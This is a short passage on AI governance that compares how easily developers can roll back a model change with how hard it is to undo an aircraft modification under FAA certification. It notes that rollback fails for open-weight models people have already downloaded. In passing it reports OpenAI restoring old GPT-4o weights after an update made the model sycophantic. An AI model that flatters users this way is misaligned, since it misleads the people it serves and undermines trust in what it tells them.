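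Developers can undo changes to a model more easily than manufacturers can undo changes to an aircraft. Removing a modification from an aircraft may itself be a significant change, unless the company planned for removal and the FAA recorded the certification basis for the aircraft without the modification. A developer that has kept the old weights can restore the exact model that it assessed, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic update of GPT-4o. The old safety claims then apply again, as long as the model's tools, filters and uses are the same as before. This works only while the developer controls every copy, so it doesn't help with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
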